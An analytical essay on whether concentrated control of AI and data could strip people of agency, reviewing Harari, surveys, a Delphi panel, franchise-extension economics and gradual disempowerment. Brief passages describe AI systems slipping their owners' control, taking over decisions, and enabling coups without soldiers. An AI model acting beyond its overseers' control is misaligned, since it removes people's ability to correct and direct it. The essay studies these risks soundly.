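# Could concentrated control of data and AI strip people of agency? The "biological gadgets" argument and its critics

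## The argument step by step, and what agency means

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that once took human thought, such as translating a letter, writing software or deciding who gets a loan. As these systems improve, scholars and journalists have begun to ask who will hold power over other people. Some worry that it will be a few companies, governments and armed forces, because they control the strongest systems and the personal data behind them. Everyone else would still live and work, but as living parts of machinery that somebody else runs. "Biological gadgets" is a polemical name for people in that condition.

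The argument claims that people would lose agency, meaning the ability to form their own aims, choose among real options and affect the outcome. Whether they would lose it depends on several separate claims, which proponents tend not to distinguish.

### Where the image comes from

The phrase "biological gadgets" seems to have no traceable author, though one academic article comes close to it. In *Artificial intelligence as a tool for data, economic and political hegemony*, Dakakni (2025) fears that people are turning into "dollar-rated, datafied, profit-rendering entities". Hegemony is the dominance of one group over others, and datafying a life means turning it into records that a company can analyse and sell.

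Deema Dakakni, who works in the English department of the Lebanese American University, builds her case in stages. Phones, watches, browsers and chatbots record what people do. Companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta combine these records into profiles and use them to sell goods. Buyers and sellers gather on large platforms, which lets the platforms' owners dominate the market. The platforms also rank what appears on a screen, so their owners choose what people read. Meanwhile, automation removes middle-income jobs, leaving a steep social pyramid that reminds her of feudal Europe. In her account, governments are the companies' partners or targets, and powerful states race to build AI weapons.

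The article is poor evidence. Dakakni reviews other people's writing, admits that the review lacks an empirical part, and gets some facts wrong, such as saying that Amazon owns the Washington Post, which belongs to Jeff Bezos personally. Worse, she passes on a claim that vaccines could carry tiny robots into the body, to be activated remotely over 5G networks against people who do not comply. Nobody has shown that such a device exists. The steps of her argument are still useful because more careful writers follow much the same ones.

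Several commentators used related images in 2026. In *Harvard Professor Warns That AI Execs Are Pushing World Toward Factory Farming*, Landymore (2026) reports that the historian Jill Lepore speaks of the "factory farming of humans" and of an "artificial state" in which corporate machines govern without the people's consent. She adds that this state does not exist yet. In spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), the columnist Joel Kotkin describes technology magnates as oligarchs who see a chance to consolidate their power. Russ White, a veteran internet engineer, comes closest to the image of people as "biological gadgets". In his essay for Imagining the Digital Future's *The Great Divide*, part of an Elon University collection, he expects people to go from using tools to being "the systems' tools".

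The idea is much older. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that an organisation that uses people as cogs and levers makes them parts of a machine, even though they are flesh and blood. Sixty years later, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar complaint about the web. His *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) objects to websites that reduce a person to entries in a form, and to the way people reduce themselves to fit. The term "biological gadgets" may well echo his title, though that is a guess. In "The Society of Algorithms" (2021), the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the people at the top a "coding elite", who control the software and data and depend on the labour of a much larger group that earns little or nothing for it.

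The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives the fullest popular statement of the argument in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). He argues that liberal democracy flourished in the twentieth century under technological conditions that may not last. Earlier machines competed with people only in manual skills, but AI also competes in cognitive ones, and Harari knows of no third kind of skill to which people could turn. He thinks a "useless class" might emerge by 2050. People who lose their economic value might then lose their political power, while the same technology makes them easier to watch and, he thinks, favours governments that gather all information in one place. Even where elections survive, people may hand more and more decisions to algorithms because they learn from experience that the algorithms choose well.

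Harari uses chess as a warning. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a human and a computer together still played better than a computer alone. Then the human partner stopped adding anything. In December 2017 Google's AlphaZero, which had taught itself the game in four hours, played a hundred games against a former computer champion, won 28 and drew the rest. Harari extends the lesson to policing and medicine, but unlike chess, these fields don't have fixed rules or an undisputed winner.

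### The five premises

Put in order, the argument has five premises.

1. AI outgrows human abilities. The capability gap, which is the difference between what people can do unaided and what the strongest AI systems can do, becomes wide across most kinds of work.
2. A few actors control these systems and the data behind them. They form a controlling elite: the small set of company owners and executives, officials and commanders who decide how to use the strongest systems and the largest data stores.
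3. The elite can steer people, and people also defer to the systems. Steering means changing what people believe or do by choosing what they see, hear or are offered. Deference means accepting a system's output in place of one's own judgement.
4. The elite needs people less, so people lose bargaining power, the influence they have because others need their work, taxes, votes or military service.
5. No check reverses any of this. Courts, elections, rival firms, strikes and regulators fail, or act too late.

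The conclusion is that most people lose their agency and serve as components of systems they do not govern.

An argument with five premises is easier to believe than it should be, because each step sounds plausible on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true. The chance that all five were true would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. The real premises support each other (a wide capability gap makes it easier to do without workers), so the chance would be higher than that. But several different arguments use the "biological gadgets" image, and none of them needs all five premises.

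| Version | How people lose agency | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | Nobody needs their work, so nobody has to heed them | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Manipulation | They keep their jobs and votes, but others shape what they want | 2, 3 (steering), 5 |
| Dependence | They hand decisions to software because it is convenient | 3 (deference), 5 |
| Servitude | Owners use them as cheap, replaceable parts | 2, 4, 5 |

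Harari argues mainly that AI could make people irrelevant, and secondarily that it could manipulate them or make them dependent. White warns of servitude and, unusually, expects AI systems not to improve dramatically. In his account they stay opaque and error-prone, people trust them anyway, and employers use them to reduce the intelligence a job requires until almost any trainable person can do it. Workers then lose bargaining power because each is easy to replace. The futurist Richard Slaughter is more sceptical still. In *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma* (2024), he doubts that "AI" is a credible notion and prefers "machine learning", yet he too fears for human agency in the hands of technology companies. Proof that AI had hit a ceiling would therefore badly damage the argument about irrelevance, but not those about manipulation, dependence and servitude.

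Harari's version of the argument can also work with a smaller gap between AI and human ability than it first seems to need. He points out that AI doctors could all receive news of a disease at the same instant, which human doctors cannot do. In some lines of work, that advantage might justify replacing everyone, even while the best humans remain better than the machine.

Every version of the argument needs premise 5, that no check reverses the process, but this premise has the least argument behind it. Slaughter writes that Google developed its methods of profiting from personal data in secret, and that its Street View photographs were in wide use before privacy lawsuits could stop them. Dakakni notes that weapons treaties rely on states to report on themselves, and that permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto an investigation. Bert Huang, a data scientist at Tufts University,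 told Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that he finds it hard to imagine any countermeasure outrunning the incentives to deploy the technology. These are reasons to expect checks to come late, but they don't show that checks will never come. Most of the people who make the argument don't really believe premise 5 and assert it in the hope of making it false. Dakakni wants governments to break up data monopolies, White wants communities to set their own limits on AI, and the summary under the headline of Harari's essay describes what will happen unless people take steps.

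The gadget image is also in tension with premise 4. Somebody wants a gadget because it is useful, but premise 4 is about people whom nobody wants. Harari considers this the worse position, since it is "much harder to struggle against irrelevance than against exploitation." By contrast, an essay published by ifa, a German institute for cultural relations, argues that what looks like automation runs on data that large computers gather from what real people do. If that is right, the elite still depends on the public, which therefore has something to withhold. The two views are compatible only if the elite needs people in bulk but can spare any one of them, so that only a collective refusal to cooperate would have an effect. White seems to have this in mind. This claim differs from Harari's and from gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people lose influence as machines replace them step by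 step in the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover.

### Four kinds of agency

VentureBeat's *AI is turning us into de facto cyborgs* defines agency as the power to think for ourselves and to act in ways that shape our lives. This definition already combines two abilities, and a person can have one without the other. It helps to distinguish four meanings of the word.

Personal choice is a say over one's own life, from what to buy to whom to marry. Skill and judgement are what a person can do or assess without help. Economic agency is the ability to earn a living and to refuse or bargain over the terms. Political agency is a share in collective decisions, through voting, protest or holding office.

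A blogger's reply to a Pew survey, *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), gives large purchases on credit as an example of a decision already out of people's control. Suppose a nurse applies for a car loan and the lender's software turns her down in seconds. She has lost some personal choice, since the car is no longer an option. Her judgement is unaffected, and she may know better than the lender whether she could repay. The hospital needs her as much as before, so she can still ask for a raise or go on strike. She can also vote and complain to a regulator. The same software has a different effect on the loan officer who used to read such applications. He can still buy whatever car he likes, but he no longer exercises the judgement his job once required, and after some years he may lose it.

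Lenders refused people long before computers, so the refusal can't be all that the nurse loses. Experts consulted by Pew Research Center (2018) worried that people have no input into such tools and never learn how they work. On that view, the nurse loses less from the refusal itself than from having nobody to argue with.

A finding about one kind of agency is little evidence about the others. A study showing that doctors lose a skill when software assists them, for example, would be no evidence about whether doctors are losing the vote. Formal rights are also a poor guide to whether people have every kind of agency. Harari imagines countries that keep a "facade of free choice and free voting" while the public exerts less and less control. People in such a country would keep all their rights but no longer meet the last part of the definition, which is affecting the outcome.

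The losses may also be uneven. Fabio Morandín-Ahuerma, a Mexican researcher in the philosophy of AI, predicts in the Elon collection that a minority will use AI to sharpen their own reasoning, another minority will resist it, and most people will drift into passive dependence. He expects "not a collapse of human agency, but its stratification", with the advantage going to those who already have a solid education. He offers no figures for any of the groups. If he's right, the argument's conclusion should specify which people would lose agency and how many.

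### Figurative gadgets and literal ones

In the figurative sense, a biological gadget is a person whom others direct, such as a courier who follows the route on a phone or a reader whose opinions come from a feed that somebody else arranged. In the literal sense, it is a person with a device on the skin or inside the body that monitors or controls their body or brain. Harari imagines a literal case in which North Koreans must wear bracelets that monitor blood pressure and brain activity, and a flash of anger at a portrait of Kim Jong Un could put the wearer in a prison camp the next day. This bracelet would only monitor the wearer, and making them feel loyal would take a further invention.

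Writers easily slip between the literal and figurative readings. VentureBeat's "de facto cyborgs" sounds literal, but the article is about algorithms that shape thoughts and make decisions for people, which needs no implant. Scientific American's *AI Doesn’t Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do* lists smart watches and health devices among the things that "are also using us". These devices do sit on the body, but the data they collect from it helps a company guess what to show or sell. Any influence on the wearer then comes through what they see and hear, as with an advertisement. Dakakni's article is the worst case, moving from shopping profiles to robots in the bloodstream as though one supported the other. The figurative reading needs evidence about persuasion, habit and management, while the literal one needs evidence from medicine and engineering. Harari himself suspects that rulers will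 mostly not need the literal version, because manipulation would be enough.

### Three kinds of controller

The second premise lumps together companies, governments and armed forces, which control people by quite different means.

A company exerts control through the services it offers. It can rank, recommend, set a price or close an account, and this is the form of control most people meet every day. It cannot imprison anyone, and its customers can leave if there is somewhere else to go. A government can tax, arrest and legislate, and it can compel a company to hand over data. The CLOUD Act, for example, lets American authorities demand, by legal process, data that American providers store abroad. Dakakni overstates this law in writing that it gives the United States complete ownership of data in the cloud. Voters in a democracy can also dismiss their government, a power that users do not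 have over a company's board of directors. Armed forces have the least need to persuade anyone because they can use violence. Their main restraints are the chain of command and soldiers' willingness to follow it.

An incident in Harari's essay shows how the kinds of power can also combine. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with the words "Good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's translation software mistranslated this as "Hurt them". Israeli security forces, fearing an attack with the bulldozer, arrested him, and released him once they understood the mistake. The company could not arrest anyone and, as Harari tells it, the state was acting on the company's error, so an innocent man could be arrested without either intending it.

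But the controllers can also come into conflict. Governments fine companies and sometimes break them up, companies take governments to court, and armies have overthrown both friends and enemies. A few actors could therefore control the systems without wanting the same thing. They are also a threat to each other. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports that Harari warned the rich and powerful that Stalin's state watched members of the Communist elite more closely than anyone else. Harari concludes that elites have their own reasons to prevent digital dictatorship. If elites recognize those reasons, that counts against premise 5.

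### Obedient machines and disobedient ones

Harari says people should fear AI "because it will probably always obey its human masters". He sets aside the better-known fear that AI will act against everyone, including its owners. UnHerd quotes Brett Frischmann, co-author of *Re-Engineering Humanity*, as similarly more concerned about the engineering of "unintelligent humans" than about intelligent machines. In *The silent bomb*, Rezgar Akrawi (2026) makes the case from the socialist left. He accepts that people might lose control of AI systems, but calls this the tip of the iceberg and sees a graver danger in who owns the systems and how the owners use them to shape consciousness.

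The harm in the "biological gadgets" argument would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted, which distinguishes it from the fear of a machine acting on its own. Research that makes AI more obedient makes the latter less likely but also gives the controlling elite a better tool. Slower adoption, which Dakakni recommends, might help with both dangers.

Harari's "probably always obey" was a guess in 2018, and much of the argument depends on it. David Barnhizer, who co-wrote *The Artificial Intelligence Contagion* (2019), told Pew Research Center (2023) that advanced AI systems will not revolve around their human "masters" any more than the sun revolves around the Earth. If he is right, premise 2 fails in its strong form, since nobody would control the strongest systems. Ordinary people would still be at risk, because a company can use a system it doesn't fully control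 to rank, refuse and dismiss them. They would then be exposed to both the company's aims and the system's errors.

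## What experts and the public say they fear

For about twenty years Elon University, in partnership with Pew until 2023, has asked people who build, study or regulate technology how they expect it to affect society. The organisers write to people they regard as experts, and those who wish to answer do. Four rounds dealt directly with agency.

| Answers collected | Respondents | What they had to predict | Result |
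|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | 979 | Whether AI would leave most people better off in 2030, or would reduce their agency so much that they were not | 63% better off, 37% not |
| June to August 2022 | 540 | Whether AI systems would, by design, let people easily control most tech-aided decisions in 2035 | 44% yes, 56% no |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 301 | How AI would affect twelve human traits by 2035 | Mostly negative for nine, including sense of agency |
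| December 2025 to February 2026 | 386 | Whether and when AI would play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems | 82% said within ten years |

### Four different questions

Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, asked respondents to choose between two futures. In one, AI would enhance people's capacities and most of them would be better off. In the other, it would "lessen human autonomy and agency" to the point where most were not. Neither answer fitted someone who expected people to lose agency and still be better off. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, was close to that position. In Pew Research Center's *Concerns about human agency, evolution and survival*, he is confident that algorithms will enhance people's abilities and that their agency will shrink, and he treats whether they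 will be better off as a separate question. The two answers also didn't cover the view of Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts, who put the chance that AI would leave everyone worse off below 50% but thought the possible loss so large that the gamble might still be a bad one.

Most respondents, hopeful or not, expressed worries. Reduced control over one's own life was among the five most common, along with surveillance, lost jobs, lost skills, and cybercrime and cyberwarfare. The 63% is therefore not a count of people who expected humans to keep their agency.

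The 2022 question was narrower, asking whether designers would build AI systems so that people could "easily be in control" of most decisions they make with the help of technology. *The Future of Human Agency* reports that 56% said no. Some of them blamed the owners of the dominant platforms, who have little reason to hand control to users. Others blamed the users, who like convenience and leave the settings alone, or the systems, which can be opaque even to their makers. Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science, pointed out that people can override a search engine's defaults but mostly don't. That is a good reason to expect people to defer to AI systems, but it isn't really about how the systems are designed. The respondents also answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they had not yet seen the public take up chatbots.

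In *Being Human in 2035*, Anderson and Rainie (2025) asked about each trait separately, which makes the answers easier to interpret. Respondents expected mostly negative change in nine traits, including sense of agency and the capacity to think deeply. For deep thinking, 50% expected more harm than good and 21% expected the reverse. Yet the same group expected people's decision-making and problem-solving to improve. Both could happen, since someone who follows good advice may decide better while feeling less in charge. But a *sense* of agency is a feeling, and people can keep it after losing actual agency, as successfully manipulated people presumably do.

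By 2026 the organisers were asking about AI's reach and how people would cope with it. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, 19% of respondents thought that AI would come to "influence, guide or control" nearly all human activity and decisions, and another 37% thought it would do so for most. That wording covers anything from a phone suggesting a quicker way home to an algorithm keeping someone in prison.

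The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) names the loss of human agency as the experts' greatest worry, the finding that matters most for the "biological gadgets" argument. This ranking may be right, but it is an editorial judgement based on some 300 pages of essays, not a count of answers to a multiple-choice question. The essay prompt asked, among other things, what new vulnerabilities might arise and how people might struggle, so some fears were to be expected. The Center also consulted large language models (LLMs, the type of system behind ChatGPT) for suggestions about the essays' broad themes, but reports that they contributed nothing substantial.

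None of the four rounds included the public's own opinion. The nearest substitute is a 2026 question that asked experts, who think about AI far more than the public does, to guess how satisfied most people would be with AI's influence over their lives. Of the experts, 31% expected more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 32% expected the reverse, and 33% expected equal amounts.

### Why the rounds do not make a trend

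Pessimists made up 37% of respondents in 2018 and 56% in 2022, but these figures can't show that alarm is rising because the questions were different. The first was about being better off, and the second was about how companies would design their products. The 2026 question was different again, and some of the 56% who expected AI to influence most or nearly all decisions may welcome that influence.

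None of the samples is random, so the percentages describe only the people who replied. The center invited more than 2,000 people in 2025 and heard from 301, or about 15%. A year later it invited more than 4,000 and heard from 386, or under 10%, though that rate is approximate because recipients could pass the link on. People who already worry about AI may have been more willing to write a response, or enthusiasts may have been.

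One question, about whether respondents had help from an LLM with their responses, was worded identically in both rounds. In the 2025 round, 18% of those who answered it said they had some, compared with 26% in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's 2026 round. A different mix of respondents could account for the rise.

Comparisons within a round are safer. The same 301 people judged all twelve traits on one scale, and they were gloomier about agency than about curiosity. Worry about lost control appears in every round, but this is weaker evidence because some of the same people expressed it in more than one round. About half of those invited in 2026 came from the organisers' earlier studies, and Barry Chudakov, a futurist who runs a research consultancy, appears in the 2018, 2022 and 2026 rounds. The recurrence is better evidence of a lasting concern within one community than of separate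 groups reaching the same conclusion.

All of these answers are forecasts, and none of the four studies observed anyone losing agency. The earliest forecast is for 2030, so nobody can check its accuracy yet.

### A panel that rated the risks

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three.

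The experts considered 24 risks, and each rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they are, and once assuming that both would take practical, affordable precautions. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible equivalent such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

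Power centralization, one of the study's 24 risks, is close to the argument's second premise, that a few actors control the strongest systems. It means that AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own the strongest systems. The experts rated its severity at 3.47 out of 5 on average, fourth on the list, although only 0.05 of a point separates first place from fifth. They gave it an 18% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) and 11% with precautions. Asked to choose up to three top worries, 23.5% of the whole panel included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

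Loss of human agency and autonomy was a separate item, covering people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce their control. It did not make the top five for severity or the panel's top five worries. With precautions in place, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only five were above 10%. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so its chance must be between 5% and 10%.

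Loss of agency appears to rank first among Elon's respondents but lower with the Delphi panel. I suspect much of the difference comes from the measuring scale.

The scale has ten kinds of harm, including injury, financial loss, and damage to civil rights or privacy, but a person's gradual loss of the habit of making their own decisions may not fit any of them. One panellist gave some weight to severe harm from lost agency because of suicides linked to chatbots. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture the thresholds for security threats than for gradual social change. The results for overreliance on AI fit this explanation, since it ranked eighth among the panel's worries but twentieth for severity.

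The same scale makes the figure for power centralization harder to interpret. One panellist who expected severe harm was thinking of large companies squeezing out AI start-ups, with heavy losses for investors and creditors. That may well happen, but it would not strip people of agency. The 18% is therefore not the probability that an elite comes to direct everyone else.

It may also be too high for what it does measure. The panellists specialise in AI risk, and some nominated themselves. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with a proven record do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, though one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

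Comparing the two scenarios is more useful, because the same people rated both. They expected precautions to cut the chance of catastrophe from competition between AI developers by ten percentage points, to 7%, but to cut the chance from power centralization by only seven points. One panellist said this was because the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the process hard to reverse by technical means. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, suggests that such problems may call for competition policy and labour protections as well as guardrails on the models. These views give only limited support to the premise that no check will reverse the process, since the experts did expect precautions to help.

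### Whether people will adapt

Respondents who fear for human agency often worry about who owns AI systems as well as about the systems themselves. An anonymous respondent in 2018 called loss of agency the most-feared reversal of the AI age and complained that people depend blindly on ever more complex systems while "ownership of those systems is by the elite." David Banks of the Social Science Research Council expected AI to be very useful to a small professional class and to be used to monitor and control everyone else. Russ White, the engineer who expects people to become the systems' tools, shares this concern, as does an anonymous foreign policy expert in the 2026 round, who guessed that AI might empower 10 to 20 percent of the world's population and marginalise the rest.

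Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, disagrees with all of this. In his essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center, he predicts that "this will be our finest moment", because people have risen to such challenges before and cope remarkably well. In 2022, Jeremy Foote, a computational social scientist, said he found it hard to imagine people simply giving up their agency, since they are so inventive in using it. He expected new kinds of decisions to replace some of the old ones. Others among the 44% in that round thought companies would protect users' control because customers would demand it.

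Some of the optimism depends on the law. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted in 2022 that within a decade governments would set high standards for AI and shut down systems that didn't meet them. In 2026 he was still arguing for prohibitions, and for courts and regulators that people could appeal to. His reason was that individuals can't be expected to find the errors in complex systems on their own.

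The two camps might disagree about what counts as adapting. Many of the 2026 essayists expected most people to accept AI's influence passively and so to feel no need for resilience. If people were content to let software arrange their days, an optimist could call that successful adjustment, while White would see his prediction come true. A survey of satisfaction couldn't show which side was right, because both expect some people to be satisfied.

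Thierer bases his case on the historical record, which does include many successful adaptations. But in earlier upheavals ordinary people kept some bargaining power, which gave them a say in the terms on which they adapted. If AI takes that power away, the record becomes a less reliable guide to how well people will adapt.

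## Why rulers and owners have needed ordinary people

Britain's governing elite extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 to people who were likely to use it to tax them, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% by 1927. Why the elite agreed to this matters for premise 4, that the elite will need people less, because it shows where ordinary people's bargaining power came from.

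### Why elites shared the vote

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elite gave more people the vote because it feared a revolution and could not prevent one at a smaller loss to itself. An elite facing riots can offer the poor money, but the poor know it can stop paying once the riots end. The vote is much harder to take back, and it lets the poor set taxes in later years, when they no longer threaten anybody. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform, said he wanted to "prevent the necessity of revolution", and that nobody opposed universal suffrage more firmly than he did.

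Their model has a poor majority, a rich elite and a threat that comes and goes. In some years the poor could carry out a revolution, which would succeed but destroy part of the economy. In other years they couldn't, and the elite gives them nothing. Let *q* be the chance that any given year is a dangerous one, *T* the most that a poor person can gain from redistribution in a year, and β a number between 0 and 1 for how much people value next year relative to this one. If the poor accept payments in dangerous years instead of the vote, they give up

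β(1 − *q*)*T* / (1 − β),

which is today's value of all the transfers they will miss in quiet years. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.9. The loss comes to 7.2 years' worth of transfers if *q* is 0.2, but only 1.8 if *q* is 0.8. The formula follows from the original article, to which Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later issued a correction.

Oddly, a frequent threat of revolution can help the elite keep power. The poor can then rely on being paid often, so the elite can keep them quiet without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, introduced welfare programmes in the 1880s but kept real power away from parliament until 1919. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote sooner.

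The British record fits the theory fairly well. Years of riots preceded the 1832 reform. There was less unrest in the 1850s, and most MPs saw no need for further reform. An economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park in 1866 helped to change their minds, and the 1867 Act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Rival explanations fit less well. The influence of Enlightenment ideas on the elite does not easily explain why reform came decades later in Germany and Sweden than in Britain and France. If the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli extended the vote in 1867 to win over new voters, he miscalculated, since his party lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson accept, however, that changing values explain much of women's suffrage, which did little to redistribute money from rich to poor.

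Evidence from other countries is more mixed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded the two men and Simon Johnson that year's economics prize, reviews this evidence. One study of about 60 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 found that more than half involved the kind of conflict over wealth that the theory predicts. The political scientist Daniel Treisman examined 270 episodes of democratisation since 1800 and found that popular mobilisation came before at least three-quarters of them. But he judged that only a third were deliberate choices by the elite, and that in the rest the rulers blundered into democracy. The Academy replies that he defines a blunder very broadly and automatically rejects the theory wherever one ruling group replaced another before the transition, which happened in 49% of his cases. Even if Treisman is right, popular mobilisation still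 mattered, and rulers may just have been worse at calculating than the theory assumes.

In this theory, ordinary people win concessions because they are dangerous. The "biological gadgets" argument is mainly about whether they are useful. Either can give people power without the other, since unemployed people can storm a palace and workers who would never riot can stop a factory by staying at home.

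### A ruler's arithmetic

In a 2006 book, Acemoglu and Robinson added repression to the elite's options. In the Academy's summary of their rule, the elite will not repress people if it would do better by giving up power peacefully. The illustration below applies that rule and adds the ruler's income from other people's work. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose that people demand votes, schools or higher wages, and that these concessions would cost the ruler 20. Repression costs 10 directly, for police, prisons and informers. It also costs half of the ruler's revenue from labour, *L*, because people who are on strike, in prison or in exile produce less or nothing. The ruler therefore represses if

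10 + 0.5*L* < 20,

which is true whenever *L* is below 20.

| Labour revenue | Direct cost of repression | Lost labour revenue | Total cost of repression | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 30 | 40 | Concede (20) |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 | Repress |
| 30 | 10 | 15 | 25 | Concede (20) |
| 30 | 4 | 15 | 19 | Repress |

The ruler concedes when labour revenue is 60 but not when it is 10. In the last row, AI cuts the direct cost of repression to 4, for example by doing the work of informers. This raises the threshold from 20 to 32, so a ruler who earns 30 from labour switches to repression even though people's work is worth as much as before. AI could therefore weaken people's position both by replacing their work and by making them cheaper to control.

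Much depends on the assumption that repression destroys half of labour revenue. Slaveholders in the American South needed labour badly and still repressed the people who did it, because they could force them to pick cotton. If repression cost the ruler only a tenth of labour revenue, it would cost 16 in total with *L* at 60, and the ruler would gain by repressing. Being needed protects people only if forced work brings in much less than willing work, or if they can leave. The vote alone may not protect them either. Former slaves in the South gained the vote after the Civil War, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that the plantation system survived for decades. Landowners kept wages low by restricting workers' movement, using intimidation and violence, and taking the vote away again.

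The model omits a good deal:

- Repression can fail, and the soldiers and police who carry it out may refuse. Some researchers fear that AI would let a small group stage a coup without them.
- Rulers have rivals, who may seek popular support by offering more.
- Some rulers have moral or religious reasons not to shoot people.
- Concessions can pay for themselves, as schools do when they make workers more productive.
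- AI might make the ruler so rich that 20 is a trivial price for a quiet life. People might then also demand much more than 20.

The model also starts with people who have no rights, whereas citizens of democracies already have parties, unions and courts that would resist a ruler who tried to take their rights away. The Academy points out that all 27 countries that one dataset counts as democracies in 1920 were also democracies in 2020, though comparing only those two years misses interruptions such as Nazi rule in Germany.

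### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of reasoning from rulers to whole societies. They make six claims.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
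3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, humanity could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps for good.

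About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If companies paid for AI instead of workers, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. In culture, the harm from bad ideas has had a natural limit, because communities that adopted ruinous ones tended to fail, and the ideas disappeared with them. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such ideas without a human community to sustain them. States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs humans to staff the secret police, and those officers can use their discretion or refuse an order.

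Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can run in either direction. The state can regulate companies and the public can criticise both, but for decades the tobacco industry used its profits to sway governments and public attitudes. They also point out that a remedy in one system can create a weakness in another. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone by taxing AI companies. People would have an income, but they would depend entirely on the state's payments, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. This is a serious objection to relying on a basic income alone.

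Kulveit and colleagues argue that nobody has to plan any of this. A company adopts AI because its competitors do, a government adopts it because rival states do, and each decision looks sensible at the time. The result could be a world in which people live "much like cattle in an industrial farm", fed by systems they neither understand nor influence. This resembles Lepore's "factory farming of humans", but it doesn't require anyone to be in control. Company owners could lose their influence too, if AI systems came to make the decisions that matter. The argument therefore supports the "biological gadgets" conclusion but not the picture of a controlling elite that benefits from it.

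In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. A government that depends on oil revenue has little reason to educate its people or listen to them, and they expect companies and governments that get their income from AI to treat people the same way. This might begin with what they call "pyramid replacement," in which a company first stops hiring junior staff, then replaces the layers above them one by one until it reaches the top. Unlike many pessimists, they think wider access to AI would help. They want developers to build tools that make individuals more productive, so that income and power stay spread out, and they want stronger democratic institutions to keep them that way.

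*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), considers a world in which small organisations and even individuals can afford to run the most advanced systems. This seemed more likely when he wrote, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong model that anyone could download. The leading AI companies could then no longer coerce a country by cutting off its access. But he thinks the elite would still stop depending on human labour, however many firms sold the replacement. Premise 4 could therefore be true even if premise 2, that a few actors control AI, were false. People who owned AI systems would have something to live on, but if everyone owned the same system, nobody would gain much leverage by refusing to share it.

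Carvalho presents his scenario as an unlikely extreme. His essay and the other two works do not test the mechanism, and some of the background facts are disputed. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of US output as stable for more than a century, whereas Carvalho cites research finding that workers' share of income was at its lowest since the Great Depression. The better evidence comes from times when rulers' need for people rose or fell.

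### Soldiers, oil and factory workers

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects because they needed their taxes and military service. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argued that very large armies arose because railways could move and supply them, and declined because of precision weapons. Political rights often grew while armies were large. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle", and Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men in 1918, after a war in which millions had served.

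But military service didn't reliably bring rights. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 and had no national parliament until 1906. Black Americans fought in both world wars, and southern states still kept most of them from voting until the 1960s. Sweden stayed out of the First World War. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, its conservatives conceded reform in 1918 because of an economic crisis and workers' protests, with revolution in Russia and unrest in Germany as a warning. Germany became a democracy while army units were in revolt. Rulers seem to have conceded most when they could no longer count on people to obey, which happened more often in countries where rulers needed a lot of people.

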